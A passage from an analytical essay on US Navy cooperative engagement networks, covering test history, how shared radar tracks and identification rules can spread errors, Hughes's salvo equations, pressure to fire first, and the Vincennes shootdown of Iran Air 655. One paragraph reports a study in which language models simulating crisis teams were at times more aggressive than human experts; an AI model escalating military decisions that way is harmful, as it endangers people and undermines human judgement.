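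In June 1994 the group fired live missiles at drones near Puerto Rico. The first remote engagement was deliberately easy. The drone flew high, and the testers stopped the firing cruiser's radar from reporting, so its crew had to rely on the other cruiser's data. (In the paper's text, Anzio fires using data from Cape St. George, but one caption reverses the ships' roles.) Later tests used drones that skimmed the sea behind jamming aircraft. In "almost all cases", the interceptors came close enough to destroy the target.

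The tests are good evidence that the method works, but they don't show how often it works. The paper gives no count of shots or misses, and the laboratory that invented CEC also ran the tests. The crews also knew that a drone was coming. On the display from one of the firings, an identification rule had marked most aircraft as "unknown assumed friendly", and the firing ship labelled the drone an assumed enemy just after the drone's launch. Identification would be much harder in a real attack.

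The Eisenhower group took CEC to the Mediterranean that autumn. The Navy had certified it only for tests, so the crews had to switch to a mode without CEC for normal operations.

For the Mountain Top trial, planned for early 1996, the Navy and its laboratories would put a radar and an illuminating beam on Kokee Mountain, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, to stand in for an aircraft. An Aegis cruiser offshore would fire at a drone below its horizon, and the equipment on the mountain would track the drone and illuminate it for the interceptor. The 1995 paper predates the trial, so it describes the design but gives no results. Calculation shows that a radar at 1,000 metres can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 139 km, five times as far as the ship in the time budget can.

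### Hue City and Vicksburg

The network's next problems arose aboard the ships. In 1998, software problems kept the cruisers Hue City and Vicksburg from deploying with a battle group, according to Richard Price, a naval analyst at the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. He said the Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the ships' computers, but the computers did not work together properly and had only a limited ability to launch weapons. Admirals then met, and the order was to "fix it" (Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998)).

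Price said the reason was that CEC had to connect old and new systems from different suppliers, each with its own software and database. Five ships had tested CEC in 1994, so Route Fifty's description of the two cruisers as the first ships to get it cannot be right. The cruisers may have been the first with a particular version.

Part of this weakness had already appeared in a 1984 test of Aegis. *Navy Interoperability*, by CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, reports that analysts found Aegis excellent at tracking aircraft but much less effective at sharing the tracks over data links.

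The Navy postponed CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000. GAO wanted Congress to deny the programme's $47.3 million for fiscal 1999 because it was too early to buy more systems. Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998) adds that the Navy still had $26 million from the previous year, enough to keep production going.

By September 2000 both cruisers were back at sea in a CEC test. The full evaluation took place in spring 2001, about three years later than the developers had planned in 1995. In a technical test that February, eleven ships and sites ran the network for four hours with 800 to 1,000 tracks across roughly 1,300 by 1,500 km. The Navy's test force judged the shipboard system effective and suitable for operations. Grant, who ran the laboratory's CEC programme from 1996 to 2001, called this "unconditional acceptance" in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (2002) and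 said it was unusual for something so large and complex.

### What later testers found

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the services' own testing, agreed that CEC was effective and suitable but listed problems with it. The Pentagon approved full production for ships in April 2002 and directed the Navy to fund quick repairs. The 2003 edition of DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reported no evidence that the Navy would soon demonstrate most of these repairs. Some of the faults were in the combat systems connected to CEC, so changing CEC alone could not fix them.

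DOT&E reported in the 2004 edition of *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* that the network's tracking was generally excellent, but that the picture on the operators' screens got worse when the ship combined it with data from Link 11 and Link 16. DOT&E did not explain why. A likely cause is that the older links delivered a second, less accurate track of an aircraft that CEC was already tracking, and the combat system failed to recognise that both tracks were of the same aircraft. Grant had described a similar effect across the services, writing that modelling for the Pentagon showed that adding an important air-defence radar to a region without connecting it to the network would only make the shared picture less clear and consistent.

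Repairing the older combat systems would have been "prohibitively expensive", DOT&E concluded, and the Navy set out to replace much of their design instead.

CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but problems kept appearing as the Navy connected it to newer equipment. In tests during fiscal 2016, DOT&E found that under certain conditions some messages did not reach every ship, so the ships had different pictures, which could impair their aim. An older Aegis ship that was helping to track targets also put unnecessary load on the network. DOT&E preliminarily concluded that the system remained effective and suitable, and it kept further details of the loading problem secret.

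The missing messages matter more than that verdict suggests. Officers who use CEC have good reason to think that the other ships see what they see. If one ship has silently missed part of the data, two officers can discuss "the same" track over the radio without realising that their computers hold different data on it.

Recent tests have often failed to show how well CEC works. The 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reports that the Navy tested CEC on a Zumwalt-class destroyer in December 2023, but equipment on a supporting unit broke down and testers could not evaluate how well the network distributed data, one of their main aims. In March 2025 the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Mustin tracked targets together in a CEC network, but mechanical and electrical trouble aboard Chosin cut the test short. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the exercises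 revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, though the public account does not specify them.

The latest public assessment is DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether the current versions of CEC on Zumwalt-class destroyers, Ford-class carriers and ships with a recent Aegis upgrade are effective or suitable. Maintenance and competing fleet demands had prevented the planned tests on the carrier Gerald R. Ford. The Navy now expects to finish testing these versions in fiscal 2028.

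More than twenty years after the Navy began full production of CEC, outsiders have no current figure for how often ships compute the same picture, or how often that picture is right. The lack of figures does not mean that CEC fails on those ships. The state of the network aboard a single ship can matter a great deal, and it came up again after the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy fighter in December 2024.

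### How one error reaches every ship

The developers praised remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to the people operating the combat system. The ship needs no extra operator, and crews in the trials had less work to do. But this transparency also means that an officer can go through the usual steps for firing without noticing that the ship's own radar has never detected the target. If he mistakes the track for his own ship's observation, he may think he has a confirmation that he doesn't have.

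*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes a separate CEC display that shows a track's history, the sensors that contributed to it and the identification rules that apply. Operators can call up this display at most stations, but they may not look at it during an attack. A plain mark on the main display for "no contact on own radar" would require less attention from a busy officer.

The network can both spread and expose errors from a misaligned radar. If radar B in the weighting example has bearings that are half a degree off, its measurements are displaced by 260 metres at 30 km. B has one-fifth of the weight, so the combined position moves by 52 metres. Every ship in the network has that error, including radar A's ship, which would have had a better track using only its own radar.

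But A's and B's readings now differ, and the computers can measure the gap. Chance errors alone would make the readings differ by about 110 metres, so a single difference of 260 metres is weak evidence of a fault. Averaging ten pairs of readings reduces the chance difference to about 35 metres, and a steady gap of 260 metres is then almost certainly due to a fault. Readings from a third radar are needed to identify which one is wrong, and are usually enough. CEC's processors test for tracks that drift apart or come together. A ship operating alone with B's radar would have no other radar's readings to compare.

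The danger is greater when the radars disagree by enough to suggest a second aircraft. At 100 km, a disagreement of half a degree puts the two measured positions about 870 metres apart. If the program treats them as two objects, it may attach the IFF reply to only one. The crew then sees a friendly aircraft and, near it, an unidentified aircraft that does not exist.

False tracks also add up across the network. Waves, birds and weather produce echoes that software may mistake for an object. The developers found that a false-track rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network. If each of eleven ships generated two false tracks an hour and shared them all, every crew would have to deal with 22 an hour, or about one every three minutes. The laboratory added processing to remove them, which helps, but any filter strict enough to reject faint clutter may also delay detection of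 a real missile whose first echoes are faint.

When one ship's track cues another ship's radar to search a particular spot, the radar accepts weaker echoes there than it normally would. If the track is false, the radar is more likely to pick up clutter and appear to confirm it. An officer should therefore give less weight to a second ship's detection if the first ship's track prompted the search.

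Identity is harder to correct than position. Adding radars improves the position estimate because their errors are largely independent. But if an aircraft's transponder is broken, five ships can query it and all five will get no reply. Grant acknowledged in 2002 that crews had to infer the identity of many threatening aircraft from their suspicious behaviour and the fact that they were not known friends. He wanted to add data on radar emissions, and detailed radar profiles taken from several angles, so that the network could recognise types of aircraft. The next version of CEC, which the Navy plans to start testing in fiscal 2027, is meant to support electronic warfare and may add some of that data.

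CEC also has an option to apply one set of identification rules across the whole network, which prevents two ships from giving one aircraft different identities. An operator on the ship that controls the network enters the rules, and every other ship's computer applies them. The rules can take account of speed, IFF and an aircraft's position relative to borders and airways. The same ship can also enter rules that recommend which ship should engage. The developers don't mention any step at which the other captains approve the rules, although each captain remains responsible for what his own ship fires at.

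Suppose each ship's computer marks an aircraft as an assumed enemy if it is outside the airways, approaching the ships and not answering IFF. An airliner with a faulty transponder leaves its airway to avoid a storm, and six ships mark it as an assumed enemy at the same moment. A careful officer calls the next ship to check. The officer there looks at his screen and agrees, but his computer has only applied the same rule to the same data.

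If the six crews had each written their own rule, and each rule had an independent 10 per cent chance of misidentifying this aircraft, the chance of all six being wrong would be one in a million. With one shared rule, it is 10 per cent. Crews have similar training and expect similar threats, so separate rules would never be fully independent, but even partial independence gives somebody a chance to object.

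CEC can spread a correct identification as quickly as a wrong one. A ship may miss an IFF reply because of interference or because the aircraft's body blocks the signal, while another ship at a different angle receives it. CEC shares that reply with every ship, so if only one of six receives it, the other five crews can also drop a suspicion they could not have resolved themselves. On an ordinary link, they would have to wait for the ship with the reply to change the track's label, then decide whether to believe that label or their own.

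A crew can usefully check for a wrong rule only with information the rule does not contain, such as a radio call to the aircraft, an airline timetable or a visual sighting by a fighter pilot. All of these take time. With the picket's data, the crew has an estimated 145 seconds for judgement against the slower missile, enough for at least a radio call. Against the faster missile it has 28 seconds, and if an officer uses them to ask the other ships what they see, they will mostly report the same data he already has.

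## What faster data and extra ships are worth in an exchange of missiles

A picket's data gives a crew more time to defend against a single missile. In a battle between two groups of ships, each side would launch many missiles at once, and the result would depend on how many got past the other side's defences. In the 1980s Wayne Hughes, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote two equations for this problem that are short enough to work by hand. They help explain why navies pay so much for earlier data and for ships that can fight together, and why a captain with good data may be tempted to shoot first.

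### Hughes's salvo equations

Naval officers had used equations of this kind for gun battles since 1902, when Lieutenant J. V. Chase of the US Navy worked out how two lines of ships wear each other down under steady fire. But missiles arrive in bunches, and a ship can go from undamaged to useless within seconds. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991), Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares made it his first law of salvo warfare that an exchange of salvoes is a series of pulses and has to be calculated step by step.

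Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the number of side B's ships that one salvo from side A puts out of action:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, B | Number of ships on each side |
| α | Accurate missiles that each A ship fires in one salvo |
| b₃ | Incoming missiles that each B ship can stop |
| b₁ | Hits needed to put one B ship out of action |
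| ΔB | B ships put out of action |

An accurate missile is one that would hit if the target did not defend itself. The equation for side A's losses has the same form, ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁, where β is the number of accurate missiles per B ship. If the result is negative, the defence has stopped every accurate missile and the loss is zero. If the result exceeds the number of ships present, the side loses all its ships and the surplus hits are overkill.

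A ship is out of action when it can no longer fight, even if it still floats. Hughes estimated that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it. Stark, for instance, stayed afloat after two Exocet hits.

### Three ships against three

Suppose each side has three identical ships. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, can stop three, and is out of action after one hit. Side A fires 12 missiles and side B stops 9, so 3 get through and disable all three B ships. Side B's salvo would do the same to side A, so if both sides fire at the same time, all six ships are out of action.

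The table changes one thing at a time, always on side A.

| Change on side A | Missiles that hit B | Missiles that hit A | B ships out of action | A ships out of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Its missiles hit before B can fire | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Each ship stops four missiles | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A fourth ship is present | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Each ship fires five missiles | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
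| Each ship can still fight after one hit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A quarter of its missiles go astray | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

One more intercept per ship saves the whole force. So does a fourth ship, because four ships can stop all 12 of B's missiles, and the fourth ship also adds four missiles to the attack. In a simultaneous exchange, an extra missile per ship saves no ships and only adds hits on B's ships that would be out of action anyway.

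The last row shows the value of good targeting data. If a quarter of A's missiles (three of 12) fly to the wrong place, the other nine are exactly as many as B can stop, so the attack has no effect.

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, compares forces by the fractional exchange ratio, the fraction of B's ships put out of action divided by the fraction of A's. A ratio above one favours A. When A's ships can take one hit and still fight, B loses everything and A loses half, so the ratio is 2. Hughes recommends the ratio for comparing forces of equal cost because nobody can know in advance how and where the ships will fight.

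Dividing the basic equation by B shows why such small changes matter so much:

ΔB/B = (αA/B − b₃) / b₁

Between equal forces, one more intercept per ship reduces the fraction lost by 1/b₁, where b₁ is the number of hits needed to disable a ship. If one hit is enough, that is the difference between losing every ship and losing none. If it takes four, the extra intercept reduces the loss by only a quarter of the force. Hughes warned that as ships' combat power grows relative to their ability to survive, battles become unstable, meaning that the side with the greater combat potential can no longer count on winning. He thought modern warships had too little staying power.

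In his analysis, the number of ships matters most. If A has twice as many ships as B, each B ship needs twice the striking power, defence and staying power of an A ship for the sides to be equal. For example, two B ships that each fire eight missiles, stop six and are disabled by two hits match four A ships that each fire four, stop three and are disabled by one. In a simultaneous exchange, each side fires 16 missiles, four get through in each direction, and all six ships are put out of action.

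### Why ships and missiles have to arrive together

A fourth ship helps only if it is present when the missiles are fired. Suppose each side has four of the ships in the example, but one of A's is late. A's other three ships fire 12 missiles, and B's four ships stop them all. B fires 16, A stops 9, and the seven that get through disable all three ships. When the late ship arrives, it faces four undamaged opponents. They stop its four missiles, and any one of them can disable it. A has lost four ships and B none, although the two sides would have destroyed each other if A's fourth ship had arrived on time.

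Chase had studied the same problem with guns. In his example, eight ships fight seven and then the missing eighth, and finish with the equivalent of 3.74 intact ships. Applied to four ships against three and then one, his method leaves the equivalent of about 2.4. In the missile version all four survive, so a ship's late arrival hurts its own side more with missiles than with guns.

Nyland (1979) pointed out in a RAND paper, *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, that missiles also have to arrive together to overwhelm a ship's last defences, and that timing could be critical when several aircraft fire at one ship. If A's 12 missiles came in two groups of six, and B's crews had time to recover between them, B could stop both groups.

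A data network can help attackers agree on a moment of impact and help defenders divide up the incoming missiles. Without it, two defending ships may fire at the same missile and leave another alone. If B's crews waste one of their nine intercepts this way, four missiles get through.

The network can also let a distant ship help defend the others from where it is. At 30 knots (56 km/h), a ship 35 km away needs 38 minutes to join them, far longer than any missile warning. An interceptor averaging 700 metres per second covers the same distance in about 50 seconds. With a picket 30 km ahead, the threatened ship has 192 seconds of warning against a missile flying at 300 metres per second. After the same deductions as before for tracking, identification, the order to fire and a safety margin, the distant ship's crew has about 100 seconds to decide. Against a missile three times as fast, the interceptor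 would arrive 15 seconds too late even if the crew decided instantly, so the distant ship can serve as a fourth defender only against the slower missile.

This also assumes that the distant crew has the track, that its interceptor has the range, and that some ship can illuminate the target if the interceptor needs it.

### What the simple equations leave out

The basic equations contain no decoys and no inattentive crews. Hughes defined extra terms for both, as well as for scouting and training. If training is left aside, his definitions combine into:

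ΔB = b₄ (σραA − δb₃B) / b₁

Each new term runs from 0 to 1. Scouting effectiveness, σ, is the fraction of A's striking power that remains after accounting for A's imperfect knowledge of where B is. Defender alertness, δ, is the fraction of B's defences that its crews use. For decoys, ρ is the fraction of missiles they fail to distract before the interceptors take effect, and b₄ is the fraction they fail to draw away afterwards.

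Alertness was close to zero on Stark, whose crew stopped neither missile. In a group, one such crew can cause the other ships to be lost too. If each of three ships can stop four missiles, together they can stop all 12 in the example. If one crew does nothing, they stop eight, and the four that get through are enough to disable all three ships. An alarm that alerts the third crew would help more here than another missile launcher.

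Decoys help much more when they work before the interceptors take effect. If defenders can intercept nine missiles from a salvo of 12, and decoys distract a quarter of the salvo early, the defenders can stop all nine that remain. If the decoys work only on the three missiles that get past the interceptors, they distract less than one on average. But the advantage of early decoys depends on the crews knowing which missiles to ignore. If they spread their nine intercepts at random over all 12, about two dangerous missiles still get through, the same as with late decoys. Better tracking can show the crews which missiles have turned away, provided the data arrives before they fire.

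The results in the table are also less clear-cut once chance is included. The equations assume that three hits disable three ships, one each. If each hit lands on a random ship, three hits disable about 2.1 ships on average, because some ships are hit more than once. Hughes also assumed that a defence stops every missile up to its limit and none beyond it, but real defences let some through. If a pair of interceptors stops each missile 91 per cent of the time, as in the simulation figures used earlier, the chance of stopping all 12 is 32 per cent. Misdirecting a quarter of the salvo leaves nine missiles and raises that chance to 43 per cent. This helps the defender but no longer turns certain destruction into certain safety.

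In *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, a thesis that Hughes supervised, Schulte (1994) used past attacks near coasts to replace some of these assumptions with estimates of how often missiles got through defenses, how often they hit, and how many Exocet-sized hits a small warship could take. But coastal attacks are a limited guide to a battle between fleets, and Hughes wrote in 1992 that no navy had yet tested missile combat in a fleet action.

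The captain also has to know how many ships B has present. Twelve missiles disable all three B ships, but if there is a fourth that A's sensors have missed, B can stop the whole salvo. A captain who thinks three and four ships are equally likely can expect to disable 1.5 on average, although the actual result will be either three or none.

The equations also include only ships belonging to A or B, and they stop counting a missile once it goes astray. A real stray missile keeps flying and may hit a tanker or a fishing boat. Faster data doesn't remove the danger to such vessels if the shared track gives one of them the wrong identity, and a larger salvo makes the mistake worse.

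Hughes's equations are useful for studying which quantity matters most and how strongly it affects the result, but they can't predict how many ships a particular network will save. Hughes didn't claim that they could predict a battle. He cited a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, which found that simple equations reproduce historical sea battles if the analyst enters what happened: which ships fired, when, at which targets and how accurately. Without those facts, Hughes argued, a detailed simulation predicts no better than a simple one.

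### Studies of networked fleets

In the late 1990s the US Navy began planning what it called network-centric operations, in which widely spread sensors, commanders and weapons work as one system. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) strongly backed the idea but found that the Navy lacked the measures to judge the results across most kinds of mission. The report recommended measuring outputs tied directly to mission success.

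It cited one number, from a study suggesting that faster and more accurate reports of bomb damage could cut the number of strikes by as much as 25 per cent, because pilots would stop attacking targets they had already destroyed. That estimate is for air strikes on land, but the same waste can occur at sea. In the row of the table with four A ships, seven missiles hit three B ships that needed only one hit each. Side A could have aimed the four surplus missiles elsewhere if it had known they were not needed.

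Two years later, RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, took up the measurement problem in *Measures of Effectiveness for the Information-Age Navy*. The report treats the Navy's claims about networking as open to question. It sets out a framework for working out how networking affects combat outcomes and which information systems help most, with a spreadsheet model as a proof of concept. Such a model makes assumptions visible. If an analyst assumes that a network saves a minute and that a minute allows one more intercept, the model will show fewer hits, but the analyst still has to find out whether crews really save that minute.

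The same gap appears in a later RAND study for the US Army, *The Impact of Network Performance on Warfighter Effectiveness* (Porche and Wilson, 2006), which set out to quantify the value of an additional improvement in networking. The study separated how well a force senses, how well it passes on the data, and how well people and software interpret the data and react. Stark's crew failed at interpreting and reacting, which a faster link would not have improved.

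Haug's 2004 *Using Hughes' Salvo model to examine ship characteristics in surface warfare* made information one of the inputs to the salvo equations. Its simulations gave one side an edge in striking power, defence, staying power, numbers or information, singly and in pairs. A navy can use this approach to compare a better network with another ship, but only if it can first quantify the edge the network gives.

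The age of the data is one part of that edge that is easy to estimate. A target ship at 30 knots moves about 5 km while a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 100 km. If the ship's position was already ten minutes old at launch, the ship may be 14 km from it when the missile arrives. If the position was only 30 seconds old, the distance is under 6 km. The area in which the ship might be is more than six times larger with the older position, and the missile's own small radar may search the wrong part of it. Fresher data reduces that risk, which in Hughes's terms raises σ.

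A more recent Navy study, *All-Domain Sensor Network Orchestration from Seabed-to-Space* (Scrofani and Miller, 2021), examined whether satellites could deliver such data. It reports on a computer model of one demanding surface battle, in which a planned constellation of low-flying military satellites relays data from sensors located from the seabed to orbit. The scenario involved more than 200 network transactions over 24 hours. The study concluded that targeting ships beyond the horizon was feasible if the satellites were available nearly all the time, though drones near the target might have to help at the end.

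If all two hundred transactions had to succeed, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance, the whole sequence would work only 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it would work 82 per cent of the time. The study found redundancy in the sensors and the network, so a single failure need not break the sequence, and these percentages are a worst case. But the study examined only one scenario, so "feasible" here means that the pieces can fit together. It recommended simulations over many conditions to measure how often the system would succeed.

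An enemy would also try to disrupt these networks. CIMSEC, a forum for writers on maritime security, gives the example of Soviet bombers that were supposed to attack American carriers more than a thousand miles from the Soviet coast. They needed timely directions from a centralized ocean surveillance network that relied on distant sensors and long-range radio. American forces could have delayed, jammed or falsified the data at several points. The bombers would still have had all their missiles but might not have known where to send them. The National Research Council gave a similar warning about American networks in its 2000 report for the National Academies. It said that networks are fairly easy to connect and that, without supervision, people may connect them in ways that create new weaknesses.

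### The pressure to fire first

In the three-ship example, the side whose missiles hit before the other can fire wins without losing a ship. A captain who waits may lose all three. The threshold formula used earlier for Stark and Jarrett, p > F / (F + M), can show how strong the pressure to fire first is. Here p is the probability that the other side is about to attack, M is the harm that firing first would prevent, and F is the harm of starting a battle that would not otherwise have happened. If such a battle is as bad as losing nine ships and waiting risks three, the captain should fire when an attack is more than 75 per cent likely. If his ships can take one hit and fight on, waiting risks only 1.5 ships and the threshold rises to 86 per cent. If each ship can stop one more missile, waiting risks nothing and he has no reason to fire first.

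The figure of nine ships is invented, and a war between major powers could bring far greater losses. A larger F pushes the threshold towards certainty, but the problem remains because the other captain is making the same calculation. If he believes that A is preparing to fire, he has more reason to fire. A may then see his preparations and take them as proof that he intends to attack, so both sides can move towards an attack that neither wanted.

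Fast data can add to this pressure. As the calculation above shows, a precise position for the enemy's ships is valuable for only a few minutes, so a captain who has just received one and expects to lose contact has a reason to use it immediately. *Overview of Study Results*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' report, noted that accurate information delivered quickly could affect how commanders apply their rules of engagement, and gave the example of a decision to attack pre-emptively in a mainly defensive situation. The chapter mentioned this as a benefit, which it is if the information is right.

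### Evidence from wargames

It is much harder to establish whether automation makes escalation more likely in practice. Researchers cannot compare how the same real crisis unfolds with slow systems and with fast ones, so they have used wargames, in which people play commanders and political leaders in an invented crisis.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a game in which the players' forces included autonomous systems. To signal resolve, the players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines, and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. This directly supports the worry and adds a mechanism not included in the salvo equations. A commander may switch to an automatic setting to send the other side a message, and so give up the time he would need to correct a mistake.

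But it was a single exploratory game, so it can show how such an escalation might happen but cannot be used to estimate how often it would. It also cannot show whether the same players would have avoided escalation with slower systems, since people escalate crises without software too.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had a much larger group, 214 national-security experts, play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. They then had language models simulate the same teams' decisions. The models' choices were fairly similar to the experts' overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions, which is a good reason not to substitute such simulations for human players.

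They compared people with language models giving the orders. The results bear on whether a staff should ask a chatbot what to do in a crisis, and much less on whether a shared radar picture makes a captain fire sooner. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may differ in either direction. To test the claim about fast data, researchers would have to give many teams the same crisis, randomly assign them faster or slower information, and compare when they fired. It would also matter whether the data was sometimes wrong, because a game with perfect data would leave out the main danger.

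### When better information lets a captain wait

Faster data could also make a captain less likely to fire early, and the case for this is about as strong. A captain fires early mainly because he fears learning of an attack too late. If the picket's data gives him 145 seconds for judgement instead of 45, he can let a suspicious contact come closer and see what it does. And if he can rely on still knowing where the enemy's ships are an hour from now, he is under less pressure to fire immediately than if he had only a brief glimpse of them.

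Early warning can also take away the other side's reward for shooting first. Suppose A sees B's missiles coming in time to launch its own before they hit. B's surprise attack then ends like the simultaneous exchange, with all six ships out of action, so B has much less to gain from it. The warning makes B less likely to attack, but A's ships are no safer if it does.

The drawback is that A must be ready to launch 12 missiles at B's ships based on a warning. Against the faster missile, A's crew would have 28 seconds for judgement even with the picket's data, and they would also need that time to defend themselves. If the warning is false, A will have started the battle. A force that can survive the first salvo and fire back later does not have to decide whether to launch on a warning, which is another argument for the staying power that Hughes wanted.

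Automatic defences can help in the same way, since they shoot at missiles and not at the ships or aircraft that launched them. With Phalanx set to automatic, Chandler's captain may have found it easier not to fire interceptors at the Silkworm in 1988, though he would have needed to rely on the gun to stop the missile in its last mile.

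## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655 (1988)

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian boats at the time, and its captain mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's Aegis radar had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off, but the captain fired because his crew gave him reports about the aircraft that the ship's recordings contradict.

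Rear Admiral William Fogarty reported on the shootdown 25 days later. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, with comments by General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty had the ship's computer tapes, which recorded each track's height, speed and IFF replies second by second and showed which buttons most operators pressed. But nobody could recover what the captain, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer did at their displays. The ship also did not record its internal voice circuits (Roberts, 1992, *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*), so the evidence of what the captain heard, and when, comes mostly from memory.

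### The gunfight

By 1988, the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf, where both Iran and Iraq attacked ships. After the attack on Stark, the Navy had told its captains that they could defend themselves before being shot at. It had received intelligence warnings of an Iranian operation around 4 July. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines also used. There was no record of an F-14 bombing a ship, but American intelligence thought that Iran might have adapted some to do so.

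At about 06:15 GMT (09:15 by the ship's clocks), an Iranian boat fired near the cruiser's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers took Vincennes north at high speed with the frigate Elmer Montgomery, asked headquarters in Bahrain for permission to engage, and opened fire on the boats at 06:43. Seven minutes later, a shell stuck in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its after gun at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center (CIC).

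### From take-off to impact

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, during this fight. American ships in the Gulf had a standing order to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so an operator on Vincennes gave the new track that label before anyone knew what it was.

| Time (GMT) | Airliner on the ship's radar | In the CIC |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, 900 feet | Radar detects it; operator labels it an assumed enemy |
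| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; forward gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire |
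| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Captain hears of a descent, probably after 06:53:45 |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Captain turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | First of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Counted back from the turn of the firing key, that interval began at about 06:50:25, just as his ship's gun jammed. For the rest of that time he was mainly watching the boats.

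The captain had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. The airliner was covering more than 6 nautical miles a minute, so the delay gave him about 80 more seconds. He thought he could not wait much longer, because his missiles were less likely to hit a target inside 10 miles and the ship had information that an F-14 might carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles.

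At about 06:51 an officer in the CIC saw that the track was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers and his adviser that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor had also checked the list of airline flights and found no match. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes the failure to find a match to the darkness of the CIC, confusion over time zones and the flight's 27-minute delay.

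The aircraft did not answer the radio, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility. Cox counts seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. But the briefing for newly arrived ships had said commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency either, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control. Some of the warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot was unlikely to think meant him. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies and kept it on the distress channel. Retuning it could take an hour, so the crew had no quick way to ask the airport's controllers what had just taken off.

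### What Aegis recorded and what the captain heard

| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and so an F-14 |
| Height | Rising throughout | Falling; 7,800 feet in the ship's report after the event |
| Speed | About 380 knots (700 km/h) in the last minute | Increasing; 445 knots in the ship's report |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre | Veering from the airway into an attack position |

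Military aircraft use Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. The control tower had assigned Flight 655 the Mode III code 6760. The code did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, since Iranian fighters sometimes used Mode III too, and neither did its climb. But Fogarty considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft did not mean to attack, and this one had climbed for seven minutes.

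Sensor error does not explain the difference. Engineers at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, found the radar data excellent. Witnesses on the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, also remembered a climb and a Mode III code close to 6760.

### The IFF gate that stayed at the airfield

IFF replies reached the operators by two routes. The main computer attached each reply to a track, and it held only Mode III replies for track 4131. The identification supervisor also had a separate device, the remote control indicator, which displayed replies from a selected distance and direction, called the range gate, without attaching them to a track.

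When the airliner took off, the supervisor selected its track, which placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen then followed the aircraft, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. If a military aircraft at the airfield replied during that time, its code would appear on the indicator while the supervisor believed he was interrogating the aircraft in flight.

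Fogarty concluded that this is how the operator came to connect Mode II code 1100 with the airliner. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft might be an F-14. Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large display.

An aircraft parked 87 km away would normally be far below the ship's horizon. But that morning a layer of air close to the sea bent radio waves along the surface and carried them much further, an effect called ducting.

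Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code. It could have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport that took off just as Vincennes fired. The C-130 was using Mode I code 11, which Fogarty thought the operators could have confused with Mode II code 1100. Only the airliner can be ruled out with some confidence, because Airbus had never delivered an A300 with Mode II equipment.

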